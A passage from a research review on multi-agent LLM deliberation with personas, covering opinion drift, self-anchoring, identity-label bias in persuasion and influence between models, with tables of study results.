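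Results from the other models support this only partly. Four of the six had their largest excess on the same question. But Claude Haiku 5.5 still had an excess of a full agent per room even though 96% of its personas agreed with one another, so a strong shared leaning evidently doesn't rule out influence.

### Where the rooms were heading

Jang and colleagues also filled some rooms with agents who all started on the same side. On six of seven questions, rooms ended with similar opinions whether they began all on A, evenly split or all on B. With GPT-6-luna, rooms that began with six supporters of a better curriculum ended with six supporters of childcare funding, though no agent in those rooms had favored childcare funding in the first probe.

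The agents' starting positions mattered in some cases. On climate technology, all six agents in GPT-6-luna's rooms ended on Position A when they had all started there, but an average of only 2.3 ended on A when all six had started on Position B.

Rooms usually moved towards the side that most personas had chosen in the survey, which is not always the side the model chooses without a persona. Without a persona, GPT-6-sol chose climate adaptation over energy transition only 1% of the time, but its personas chose adaptation 97% of the time and its rooms ended almost unanimously in favour of it. The movement in this case comes from how the model plays Korean citizens.

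The personas' opinions also differ from those of real Koreans. Jang and colleagues compared their personas with two national surveys of about 3,000 people each, broken down by characteristics such as age, sex and education. The gap averaged 29 percentage points across groups and questions, and 21 points for the best-matched group.

The personas also did not reliably match humans on which groups supported a policy more. In 110 comparisons between groups, they matched the direction of the human difference 49 times, reversed it 51 times and showed no difference 10 times. Among the 39 comparisons where the human groups differed by more than five points, they matched 14 and reversed 19. For example, older personas were less likely than young ones to favor stricter environmental penalties, while older Koreans were slightly more likely than young Koreans to favor them.

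Adding detail to the personas beyond basic demographics did not bring them closer to human respondents. The average gap per question was 41 points with no persona, 30 with basic demographics and 31 with a full life story. The question format wasn't the main cause of the gap either. Human respondents had ranked their choices from a longer list, while the personas chose between two positions, but the gap was still 31 points when the personas answered the original questionnaire. Their answers to it were also more alike than people's. Two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair of options almost half the time, compared with 4 to 8% of the time for two people matched in the same way.

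A small test with American personas found a similar gap of 33 points, so the mismatch isn't unique to Korea. When such discussions are used to forecast opinion, an agent's drift is doubly misleading because it happens without persuasion and moves towards a majority that may not exist.

### Restating the starting position

Jang and colleagues stopped most of the opinion change by adding one line to the first speaking prompt that told each agent which side it supported. They never repeated the line, and it didn't appear in the stance probes. The table gives the share of agents that changed sides over three rounds. For the last column, the researchers repeated the final probe after removing the agent's own turns from the transcript.

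| Model | Nothing restated | Position restated | Restated, own turns hidden from probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-sol | 48% | 0% | 14% |
| GPT-6-luna | 49% | 15% | 65% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 40% | 1% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 44% | 9% | 47% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 46% | 11% | 43% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 44% | 5% | 32% |

The line seems to work by changing what the agent says. Once an agent has argued for a side, it reads its own arguments in each later probe and answers consistently with them. In a further test, GPT-6-sol agents argued for an assigned side in an opening speech, and none changed sides afterward. Hiding one ally's speeches from the probe made no difference, but when the researchers hid the agent's own speeches, 47% changed sides. The ally comparison shows that removing some supporting text is not enough to make an agent change sides unless the agent wrote that text itself.

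This self-anchoring has several possible explanations, which Jang and colleagues don't distinguish between. The model may be keeping its character consistent, the reasons it has written may raise the probability it assigns to the position, or it may interpret "You support" as an instruction to stay on that side. If the model is following an instruction, explicitly allowing it to change its mind should make it open to persuasion again, but this might not work if its own reasons have persuaded it.

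Self-anchoring is also consistent with how freely agents change sides in ordinary debates. If nobody reminds an agent of its position, the model writes whatever opening the persona suggests, and the agent then keeps to that opening. The number of agents that change sides can therefore depend more on the first prompt than on what their opponents say.

### The Shin-Kori nuclear poll

In 2017, South Korea asked a citizen panel whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The organizers surveyed the panel before it received information, after it had studied the arguments, and after a three-day deliberation. Jang and colleagues used the published records from the first survey to build 498 agents for each model, giving each agent a respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents read a short summary of each side's case and then discussed the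 question in groups of six.

The table shows the percentage who favored resuming construction, excluding the undecided. In the last column, the agent's first speaking prompt included the real respondent's original answer.

| | Before information | After information | After debate | After monologue | After debate, answer restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – | – |
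| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 | 51.4 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 | 52.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 | 43.2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 | 51.8 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 | 52.8 |

The real panel barely moved during the deliberation, from 59.3% to 59.2%, while the simulated groups moved by up to 18 points. All six models ended with a majority for halting construction. Removing the other agents again made little difference in most models. The other agents had the largest effect in Claude Haiku 5.5, where the debate ended nine points lower than the monologue and further from the real result.

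The panel's average could stay steady even as individuals changed their opinions. The share of undecided people fell from 35.8% to 3.3%, and people may also have switched in opposite directions. The organizers released individual answers only for the first survey, so nobody can check whether the agents change their opinions as particular people did.

The comparison is also uneven. The real participants heard experts, asked questions and had moderators, while the agents read summaries of about 340 Korean characters and spoke three times each. A longer simulation might give different results. But in five of the six models, the agents' opinions already differed significantly from the panel's before the discussion.

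Unlike in the national surveys, the agents usually identified which groups were more supportive, doing so correctly in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons, depending on the model. The profiles included party affiliation this time, which probably helped on a politically divided issue.

Restating the respondents' original answers to the agents brought the final results closer to the panel's, mainly because the agents followed the restated answers. When the restated answer contradicted an agent's current opinion, 88 to 100% of agents ended on the side of the restated answer. Accurate totals obtained this way therefore largely repeat the survey data that went into them.

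Jang and colleagues also checked whether the models were using their knowledge of the real event, which for all six included the panel's recommendation to resume construction. When the researchers replaced the reactors' name with a fictional one, no model's result moved more than two points closer to the real one, and three moved further away.

Wali and Tayyab gave American personas policy briefings and found that the errors differed by model. Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B personas became 1.04 to 1.42 points less hostile to the opposing party, five to seven times the change in the real voters. GPT-5.1 personas became 0.50 points more hostile, and DeepSeek V3 personas hardly changed. The agents did not talk to each other in the main experiment, so these errors concern how personas respond to information.

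The pasta control changes how large the errors look. GPT-5.1 became 0.75 points less hostile after reading the control's irrelevant articles, so the policy content left it 1.25 points more hostile than the irrelevant articles did. More than half of Gemini's apparent moderation also occurred with the irrelevant articles.

Simulated groups can still reproduce some human results. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) repeated three foreign-policy experiments with GPT-4o agents. One tested whether people take more risks when a choice is framed in terms of losses. Some groups discussed as equals and others advised a leader. The direction of the effect matched that in the human groups in five of six comparisons. But in the original experiments, group discussion had not significantly reduced people's individual biases, so simulated groups could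 match the human groups even if the agents ignored each other.

### One argument from four sources

If agents anchor on their own words, an argument should persuade an agent more when it is presented as the agent's own. Jang and colleagues tested this with the Shin-Kori agents. Each agent read a statement against its current position and answered the stance probe again. The researchers used the same statement in four conditions, labeling it as the agent's own last turn, an expert's opinion or another participant's comment, or giving no source. The table shows how many agents moved to the side the statement supported.

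| Model | Own last turn | No source | Expert | Another participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-sol | 93% | 75% | 34% | 18% |
| GPT-6-luna | 92% | 91% | 76% | 57% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91% | 43% | 42% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 83% | 37% | 22% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81% | 36% | 15% | 19% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 85% | 42% | 16% | 11% |

In all six models, the statement was most effective when presented as the agent's own. Attributing it to another speaker, whether an expert or another participant, made it less effective than giving no source. Experts were more effective than participants in five of the six models.

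Even the figures for peers may overstate persuasion. The researchers took each agent's previous position from a separate run, and some agents would have answered differently even without hearing from peers. The 10% for DeepSeek may therefore include few cases of actual persuasion.

The high figures for the agent's own turn are also hard to call persuasion, because the label changes the agent's apparent history as well as the source of the argument. An agent that appears to have just argued for halting construction would look inconsistent if it then chose to resume construction.

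Batra and colleagues found the same preference in three smaller models, using questions about knowledge, morality and safety. They swapped the text of an agent's previous response with that of a peer who disagreed, leaving the labels in place. Labeling a response as the agent's own multiplied the odds of that answer over the competing one by 2.1 to 3.7. Moving the response elsewhere in the prompt had almost no effect. The ownership effect therefore doesn't depend on Korean politics or on having a persona.

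### More discussion without more polarization

Group polarization is the tendency of a group to move further in the direction it already favors. Moscovici and Zavalloni studied it in people in 1969. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested for it in four agents that started with ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from −3 to +3. The agents discussed a question until they agreed and then rated it again individually. Polarization should raise the average rating above its starting value of 1.5.

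Over 24 runs with three models, the average fell by 0.09 points. The researchers then repeated the runs after adding a sentence based on a proposed explanation of polarization to every agent's profile.

| Sentence added to the profile | Predicted effect on the average | Measured effect | Speaking turns (2.5 without it) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers to say what it thinks | Higher | +0.09 | 6.2 |
| Responds to unfamiliar arguments | Higher | +0.19 | 2.3 |
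| Cares about the question | Higher | −0.08 | 3.8 |
| Treats the question as one of fact | Higher | −0.03 | 2.8 |
| Doesn't want to hold up the group | Lower | −0.23 | 2.3 |

Only the last effect was clearly different from zero. Encouraging agents to say what they thought made discussions two and a half times as long but didn't reliably make opinions more extreme. Most groups settled near the middle of their initial range.

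The requirement to agree probably encouraged this compromise. The baseline discussions also averaged only 2.5 turns among four agents, so at least one agent often said nothing. Because the comparison changes a sentence in the profile but keeps the other agents, it measures the effect of that sentence, not how much peers contribute.

Another of the paper's experiments shows how the effect of an instruction can look like social influence. Sixteen agents repeatedly decided how much to give to a shared fund, in groups of four that changed every round. Telling them that they tended to copy the people around them raised the average contribution by 1.76 credits. Contributions were already higher in the first round (7.3 credits instead of 5.7), before the agents had seen what anyone else gave, so the instruction had made them more generous even without influence from other agents.

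### Discussions in which peers matter more

Other experiments with solitary controls have found much stronger peer effects. Fadel and colleagues measured the variance of their agents' stances, which is zero when they all agree. It started at 0.57 both for agents working alone and for agents in groups. Among the solitary agents, it fell to 0.32 by the second round and then hardly changed. In the groups, it was only slightly lower at that point, at roughly 0.27, but it kept falling and reached 0.11 by round ten. The final variance was lower in the groups than among the solitary agents in 98 of 108 runs.

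The early loss of variety therefore came mostly from the agents themselves, while the effect of peers built up later. Jang and colleagues stopped after three rounds and may have missed some of this later influence. The instructions could also explain part of the early drop, since Fadel and colleagues told agents only in the first round to match the strength of their language to their assigned stance.

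The prompts in this study also reminded every agent of its initial belief in each round, but the groups still converged. This is probably partly because the reminder said the agent could "change or maintain" that belief, whereas Jang and colleagues' line only said which side the agent supported. The agents also had less of their own text to anchor them, because each reread only its own latest message.

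Batra and colleagues provide more direct evidence. Their agents had no personas and answered questions with fixed options. Of the groups that disagreed at the start, about 94 to 99% were unanimous after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 36% when the agents reconsidered alone.

Researchers also tested whether the agents' own written reasoning had led them to their new answers. They took agents that had changed their answer after reading their peers' messages and made each one answer before writing any reasoning. Depending on the model, 49% to 65% already gave the new answer, compared with 13% to 35% of agents that had changed their answer while working alone. So in many of these debates, reading the peers' messages was enough to change an agent's answer before it wrote any argument of its own.

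Several differences could explain why peers had so much less effect in the Korean rooms. Fadel and Batra's teams used small models, which may give in more easily. Batra and colleagues' questions often had a correct answer, which gives an agent a better reason to adopt another agent's answer. Jang and colleagues tested discussion in only three policy areas, always with six agents, and mostly on questions where the personas strongly favored one side. None of these studies varied the model, the question and the length of discussion separately, so it is unclear which of them accounts for the peers' influence.

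## How a speaker's identity label changes the weight of the same argument

In a synthetic deliberation, agents usually receive each message labeled with its author's persona, such as a woman, a Black person or a fellow engineer. Li and colleagues measured the effect of these labels by keeping the opening messages fixed and changing only the personas.

### Two tasks with fixed opening messages

The first task used 455 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Li and colleagues had removed questions that their models always got right or always got wrong. One agent started with a correct answer and the other with a wrong one.

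The second task used 854 contestable claims about politics, ethics and society, such as whether police officers should have to wear body cameras. The persuadee started out for or against the claim, and the persuader argued the other side. Li and colleagues left out claims about gender or race, on which the personas might have had opinions of their own.

Each persona was a single identity label: man, woman, trans man, trans woman or non-binary person, or White, Black, Asian or Hispanic. Each agent's instructions included the line "Your responses should closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona". The prompts also named the other agent's persona, for example by asking an agent to consider "the woman's answer". Every persona defended both correct and incorrect answers, and both sides of the claims, so none had the easier position overall.

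### Trustworthiness and insistence

To isolate the effect of one label, Li and colleagues paired an agent that had a persona p with one that had none, for a single round. They defined two measures over N such cases:

T(p) = (cases in which the agent without a persona adopts p's position) / N

I(p) = 1 − (cases in which p adopts the position of the agent without a persona) / N

T(p) is the persona's trustworthiness and I(p) its insistence. For example, White persuaders on GPT-4o succeeded in 75.5% of cases from one starting stance and 57.3% from the opposite one, so

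T(White) = (75.5 + 57.3) / 2 = 66.4%

With the roles reversed, White persuadees kept their stance in 25.6% and 43.7% of cases, an average insistence of about 34.6%. When neither agent has a persona, both measures describe the same conversations, so they add up to 100% (67.9% and 32.1% on GPT-4o).

The table shows trustworthiness in the persuasion task.

| Model | No persona | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
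|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.9% | 66.4% | 77.5% | 76.3% | 78.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38.3% | 34.6% | 47.5% | 40.2% | 42.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75.4% | 72.5% | 82.1% | 79.2% | 79.4% |

The gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring personas averaged 6.7 percentage points for trustworthiness and 4.7 for insistence across models, tasks and both sets of personas. Trustworthiness gaps were wider between races (8.4 points) than between genders (4.9).

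White personas had the lowest trustworthiness of the four races in both tasks on all three models. Men ranked lowest among the genders in four of the six settings, but highest with DeepSeek-V3 on science questions. An earlier experiment, *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024), also found a preference for women. In a game where one player entrusts money to another, most models sent more to women than to men.

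In Li and colleagues' experiment on GPT-4o, the White label lowered a persuader's success rate by only 1.5 points compared with no label, while the other three labels raised it by 8 to 11. Agents with male personas also persuaded more often than agents without a persona (71.6% versus 67.9%). So on this model, the gap comes mostly from extra deference to the other groups rather than from distrust of White or male speakers. The deference may arise because developers train models not to dismiss people from minorities. Li and colleagues instead compare their result to people's growing distrust of elites. The experiment doesn't test either explanation.

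The abstract also describes men and White people as less insistent, but the detailed results only partly support this. In the persuasion task, the woman was the least insistent gender persona on GPT-4o and Gemini.

The success rates are inflated. Gemini and DeepSeek-V3 rarely changed their stance in the first round, so Li and colleagues told persuadees in the single-round tests to state a stance without justifying it, which made them much easier to persuade. This fits the self-anchoring that Jang and colleagues found, since an agent that writes no reasons has none of its own to stay consistent with. The 66.4% success rate is therefore a poor guide to how often an agent would change its stance in a full debate. The differences between personas are more informative, because all personas received the same instruction.

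### Agents give way more to their own group

When both agents have personas, the effects of trustworthiness and insistence roughly add together. An agent adopts its partner's position most often when its own persona is low in insistence and its partner's is high in trustworthiness. On DeepSeek-V3, agents labeled as men adopted the positions of agents labeled as women in 78.8% of cases, and agents labeled as trans women adopted those of agents labeled as non-binary in 71.8%.

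Agents also conformed more often when their partner shared their persona. The table compares the average conformity rate across all pairs with the rate among matching pairs.

| Task | Model | Gender, all pairs | Gender, matching | Race, all pairs | Race, matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | GPT-4o | 85.9% | 86.3% | 84.6% | 86.5% |
| Science | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56.3% | 56.5% | 60.5% | 58.0% |
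| Science | DeepSeek-V3 | 54.7% | 56.9% | 56.9% | 62.6% |
| Persuasion | GPT-4o | 68.1% | 71.8% | 64.0% | 69.8% |
| Persuasion | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 43.5% | 48.8% | 33.7% | 46.0% |
| Persuasion | DeepSeek-V3 | 72.3% | 79.8% | 75.9% | 79.2% |

This in-group favoritism was clearest for contested claims. On the science questions it was usually small, and it reversed for race on Gemini.

Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Tribe*, found the same tendency with richer personas. They described each agent in a sentence covering traits such as age, profession and values, then generated other personas ranging from almost identical to completely unrelated. When an agent answered an exam question correctly on its own, the researchers showed it a wrong answer from a similar or dissimilar peer and asked again.

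Agents accepted the same wrong answer more often from a similar peer than from a dissimilar one in all 18 combinations of model and question set, by 2 to 12 percentage points. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o agents accepted the wrong answer 67.7% of the time from a similar peer and 56.1% from a dissimilar one.

The effect was larger when two peers competed. On one broad exam, when the two personas contrasted most, GPT-4o agents finished with the correct answer 87.0% of the time if the similar peer had proposed it, but only 58.0% if the dissimilar peer had. Favoritism was also stronger in subjects where the model was less accurate.

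However, similarity of persona can also suggest expertise. In one of the paper's examples, a software engineer hears from a data scientist who values analysis and an artist who values intuition. If the agent playing the engineer sides with the data scientist on a technical question, it may be responding to the data scientist's apparent expertise, whether or not it also favors similar personas.

*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) used labels that gave no information about a person. Groups of 9 to 25 agents from several newer open-weight model families played cooperative games. In one game, the agents had to agree on a leader. They had no personas and nothing to gain from favoring anyone. In each round, every agent voted and sent its vote with a short message to two others it chose.

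The researchers then looked for clusters of agents whose votes followed one another's messages, and scored how well the clusters matched the family labels, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match). Scores stayed between 0.02 and 0.08 without labels, but ranged from 0.24 to 0.76 with true labels. When the researchers shuffled the labels so that each agent had the wrong family name, scores still ranged from 0.18 to 0.69. Groups also formed around arbitrary color labels. The clusters therefore can't depend only on models recognizing text from their own family.

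The labels lowered the groups' success rate from 96% to 81%. But the clusters may reflect an attempt to coordinate rather than loyalty. The agents had to agree on a name, and the labels, like any visible category, gave them an obvious, if unhelpful, way to coordinate their votes.

### More rounds and more persuaders

The gaps that Li and colleagues found persisted in longer discussions. By the fifth round, on both GPT-4o and Gemini, Black persuaders converted White persuadees nearly 10 percentage points more often than White persuaders converted Black persuadees. On DeepSeek-V3, this gap grew from 20 points in the first round to 24 in the fifth. On Gemini, adding persuaders widened the gap from 10 points to 27.

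In one GPT-4o debate over the claim that punishment should fit the criminal, three White personas took three rounds to persuade a Black persona. When the researchers swapped the personas but kept the opening messages, three Black personas persuaded a White persona in one round.

These longer runs are less controlled than the single-round test. Only the opening messages are fixed, so the personas may also affect what the agents write later. Swapping the two personas changes both roles at once, so the gap reflects both the persuader's trustworthiness and the persuadee's insistence.

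### The same correct answer in different hands

In the science task, whether a group reached the right answer could depend on the agents' identity labels. Li and colleagues gave the correct answer to the agents with White personas and the wrong one to the agents with Black personas, then swapped the personas. The table shows the share of correct answers among groups that agreed within five rounds.

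| Model | Who starts with the correct answer | 2 agents | 4 agents | 6 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | White | 57.7% | 56.7% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4o | Black | 66.7% | 68.3% | 67.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | White | 50.5% | 68.4% | 71.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Black | 67.3% | 58.5% | 58.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | White | 61.1% | 62.5% | 67.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Black | 76.1% | 74.2% | 73.7% |

On GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, the correct answer won 6 to 15 points more often when Black agents held it than when White agents did. On Gemini this was true only for pairs, and in larger groups the correct answer won more often when White agents held it. This counts against Li and colleagues' conclusion that the biases are consistent across group sizes. The evidence for the answer was the same at the start, but the outcome depended on a racial label irrelevant to physics or chemistry.

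### Is it the label or the agent's ability?

A persona might also make a model better or worse at science, so agents with some personas might give up correct answers without any social bias. To check this, Li and colleagues tested each persona's accuracy without interaction. They concluded that accuracy varied much less than trustworthiness or insistence, and that the bias must therefore come from the interaction. The table gives the gap between the highest and lowest persona on each measure, in percentage points.

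| Model and personas | Accuracy alone | Trustworthiness, science | Trustworthiness, persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, gender | 5.0 | 1.3 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o, race | 3.3 | 5.0 | 12.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, gender | 2.2 | 10.8 | 4.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, race | 4.2 | 8.5 | 12.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3, gender | 4.4 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3, race | 5.7 | 2.4 | 9.6 |

Accuracy varies less than trustworthiness in the persuasion task in nearly every row, but in only three of the six rows for science questions, where ability matters most. DeepSeek-V3 with gender personas is another exception. Its accuracy differed by an average of 18 points from its accuracy with no persona, although the five genders differed from one another by only 4.4 points.

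*From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (2026) reports that irrelevant demographic personas changed how well single agents completed tasks, and that racial personas reduced GPT-4o-mini's performance by up to 19%.

The design of the single-round test gives a better reason to attribute the difference to the label. When Li and colleagues measured trustworthiness, the agent deciding whether to give way had no persona and read a message written in advance, so the persona could not have affected the ability of either the reader or the writer. The persona could have affected ability when they measured insistence, because the agent with the persona made the decision and was instructed to match that persona's knowledge and abilities.

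### Race labels in 2026 models

Li and colleagues used models from 2024 and early 2025, and Lei and colleagues mostly used the same generation. The closest test on 2026 models uses a game of chance instead of a debate. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) told a model about two urns, one with mostly red chips and the other with mostly blue. The model saw one chip and had to judge which urn it came from. Another participant then reported the color of a second chip from the same urn, possibly untruthfully.

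The model rated the participant's reliability from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means the report is uninformative because a red report is equally likely from either urn. The researchers changed only the participant's description, for example from "a white male professor" to "a Black male professor". They did not tell the model that 80% of reports were true.

Models often chose exactly 0.5 and almost never a value just above it, so Arnold and colleagues treat 0.5 as a refusal to assess the participant. The table shows these refusals separately from the average rating in the remaining sessions.

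| Model | Refused, Black | Refused, white | Rating if assessed, Black | Rating if assessed, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46% | 9% | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30% | 33% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% | 73% | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39% | 29% | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 0% | 0.91 | 0.86 |

All but Haiku ran at high reasoning effort. The average weight that a participant receives is

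overall reliability = (1 − share refused) × rating if assessed + share refused × 0.5

For GPT-5.6 Luna, this gives 0.54 × 0.85 + 0.46 × 0.5 = 0.69 for Black participants and 0.91 × 0.81 + 0.09 × 0.5 = 0.78 for white participants. Luna rates Black participants slightly higher when it assesses them (0.85 versus 0.81), but gives their reports less weight overall.

Opus rated Black participants higher, which resembles the pattern Li and colleagues found, while Luna's overall result was the reverse and Terra showed hardly any difference. A designer therefore can't assume that a race label will help or hurt a speaker in a new model. The game also contains no arguments. A participant reports a color that the model can't check, so the model can judge only the source.

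That may explain why the same remedy had opposite effects in two studies. Lei and colleagues told GPT-4o agents to judge answers only by their correctness, which reduced favoritism more than their other two remedies did. Arnold and colleagues told Luna to treat the description as irrelevant, and it refused to assess 63 to 93% of participants in every group, even those with no description.

Experience did help in the urn game. The researchers scored the models' ratings over twelve rounds and revealed after each round whether the report had been true. By the last rounds, the racial gap in ratings was below 0.02 in four of the five model configurations tested. This remedy isn't available for deliberations on abortion or immigration, because nothing reveals which side was right.

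### How agents weigh their own answers and their peers'

Even without personas, agents in a debate can tell their own answers from their peers', because the prompt usually marks which is which. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) studied how much this matters by running debates among five copies of the same model, in which each agent read one peer's previous answer. When the two answers differed, they recorded how often the agent adopted the peer's answer (conformity) and how often it repeated its own (obstinacy). The two rates needn't add up to 100%, because an agent can also choose a third answer.

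Conformity alone doesn't reveal a bias, since the agent may have found the peer's answer more plausible all along. Choi and colleagues separate the two causes with a mathematical model. The agent's belief consists of points spread over the possible answers, and its chance of giving an answer is that answer's share of the points. After each round, the agent adds w_self points to its own last answer and w_peer points to its peer's. If b_own and b_peer are the points that the two answers had before, then

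conformity = (b_peer + w_peer) / total points

obstinacy = (b_own + w_self) / total points

conformity − obstinacy = [(b_peer − b_own) + (w_peer − w_self)] / total points

In the last line, the first bracket is the difference in belief and the second is the identity bias.

Suppose an agent has 5 points on its own answer, 3 on its peer's and 2 on others. If it adds 1 point to its own answer and 4 to the peer's, the total is 15. Conformity is then 7/15 (47%) and obstinacy 6/15 (40%), so the agent now favors the peer's answer even though it started with more points on its own. If it instead adds 2.5 points to both its own answer and the peer's, conformity falls to 37% and obstinacy rises to 50%.

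When a model disagrees with a copy of itself, the copy's answer should on average deserve no more confidence than its own. If the model weights both answers equally, the difference in its confidence between them should average close to zero over many disagreements.

### Removing the labels

Choi and colleagues tried to make the weights equal by hiding who wrote which answer. The procedure, which they call response anonymization, works as follows:

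1. Take the agent's own last answer and its peer's, with their reasoning unchanged.
2. Delete the line that introduces the agent's answer as "your most recent opinion".
3. List both answers in random order as "Agent Opinion 1" and "Agent Opinion 2".
4. Ask for an updated answer, and repeat in the next round.

It requires no retraining. The table shows the results on professional medicine questions in the first round of debate.

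| Model | Conformity, labeled | Obstinacy, labeled | Conformity, anonymous | Obstinacy, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 80% | 19% | 51% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 27% | 50% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 62% | 38% | 51% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 54% | 39% | 39% | 55% |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 49% | 41% | 48% |

Anonymization cut the gap between conformity and obstinacy in Qwen2.5-32B from 61 percentage points to 2. Across five models and four sets of questions, it shifted agents away from their peers' answers in 18 of 20 cases. But it didn't always eliminate the gap. Llama went from favoring its peer's answer by 15 points to favoring its own by 16, even though it no longer had a label to tell them apart.

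In one of the Llama debates, the question was why a baby still had diarrhea after a stomach infection. The agent had correctly answered that it was a temporary shortage of the enzyme that digests milk sugar. Its peer also blamed milk sugar but picked the option for fructose intolerance. With identity labels, the agent repeated its own reasoning, mentioned its peer's opinion and switched to the wrong option, but without labels it compared the two opinions and kept the right one.

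Anonymization prevented more harmful changes of answer than helpful ones. On the medicine questions, it led Qwen2.5-32B agents to abandon a correct answer for a peer's wrong one 64.3% less often, but to correct a wrong answer only 14.9% less often. Overall accuracy still hardly changed.

Peers strongly influenced Choi and colleagues' agents, whereas the agents studied by Jang's and Batra's teams gave more weight to text presented as their own. Part of the difference could come from Choi and colleagues' prompt. The labeled version introduces the peer's answer with "Based on the following other agents' opinions" and then instructs the agent to consider "these agents' opinions", which an agent could take as a request to follow the peer. In the anonymous version, the same instruction covers both answers, so the two versions differ in the task's emphasis as well as in their labels.

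The effect of group size is also uncertain. The main text says that the bias can compound with more peers, but the appendix reports that the bias fell on all four sets of questions when an agent faced four peers instead of one. A second round of debate did increase the bias.

Choi and colleagues also gave the agents professional personas, including a doctor and a general assistant. The bias was smaller in these mixed groups, and anonymization still removed most of it. With labels, agents adopted the doctor's answer to medical questions 52% of the time and the assistant's 64% of the time. Without labels, both rates fell by a third. Hiding the personas did little harm here because the doctor and the assistant were about equally accurate. In a group with real differences in expertise, anonymization could remove information that agents should use.

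### What anonymization leaves in place

Anonymization removes the label but leaves the text unchanged, so an agent may still favor its own output. It may recognize its phrasing or line of argument, or it may prefer the text because that kind of writing is more predictable to the model. Del Giudice and colleagues cite earlier work supporting both explanations.

Personas make it harder to hide a speaker's identity, because they affect what an agent says. A nurse may argue from experience on a ward and a Catholic bioethicist from church teaching, and either would be easy to identify without a name. Each agent also has its own persona in its instructions, so it can look for the opinion that sounds most like its own. Researchers could have another model rewrite every message in a neutral style, but this could remove part of the argument when a persona argues from experience.

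In Lei and colleagues' study, favoritism fell close to zero once the researchers removed the persona descriptions. The peers said only which answer they believed was correct, so their text didn't reveal who they were. Agents in a synthetic deliberation write whole paragraphs in character, so hiding their names would probably reduce favoritism less.

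## How the underlying model affects who persuades whom

Two agents with the same persona can start from different answers, write different arguments and yield to persuasion at different rates if different models run them. In a mixed group, the choice of models can therefore determine which opinion prevails. Most of the experiments so far avoided this by using copies of one model.

### One exchange between two models

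Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, measured these differences without personas. They used seven open-weight models, which anyone can download: a large and a small version of Gemma (27 and 4 billion parameters), Llama (70 and 8 billion) and Qwen (72 and 7 billion), and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (20 billion). The models judged whether a text was sarcastic and whether a text was positive or negative, and answered yes-or-no questions that required common sense.

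Each model first labeled every text ten times on its own, with a short explanation. When two models disagreed, one became the listener and the other the speaker. The listener received both models' labels and explanations and chose again. The models then swapped roles.

Influence in this study is a shift in probability. For a label y,

shift = P(listener chooses y after the speaker argues for y) − P(listener chooses y alone)

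Suppose a listener working alone calls a sentence sarcastic in two of ten runs. After a speaker argues that it is sarcastic, the listener agrees in nine of ten, a shift of 0.7. After a speaker argues that it is literal, the listener calls it literal in all ten runs instead of eight, a shift of 0.2. The influence score adds the two shifts, giving 0.9 out of a possible 1. When the models' answers allowed a test in only one direction, the researchers used that direction alone, rescaled if necessary. They recorded negative shifts separately as backfiring, where the listener chose its own label more often after hearing the opposing argument.

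The ten solitary answers account for randomness in the listener's first choice, but unlike Hao and colleagues, the researchers didn't remove changes that re-asking alone would cause.

When Laustsen and colleagues tested speakers that agreed with the listener, the large models almost never changed their labels. This suggests that their labels were fairly stable, although the agreement itself may have made them more so. Llama 8B was much less stable. On the few texts to which it had always given its rarer sarcasm label, the probability of that label fell by 0.83 after Llama 70B agreed with it. Some of the apparent persuasion of Llama 8B is therefore probably instability.

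### The listener matters more than the speaker

The table shows the influence scores for sarcasm, using the largest model from each family.

| Listener | Gemma 27B speaks | GPT-OSS 20B speaks | Llama 70B speaks | Qwen 72B speaks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 27B | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Llama 70B | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
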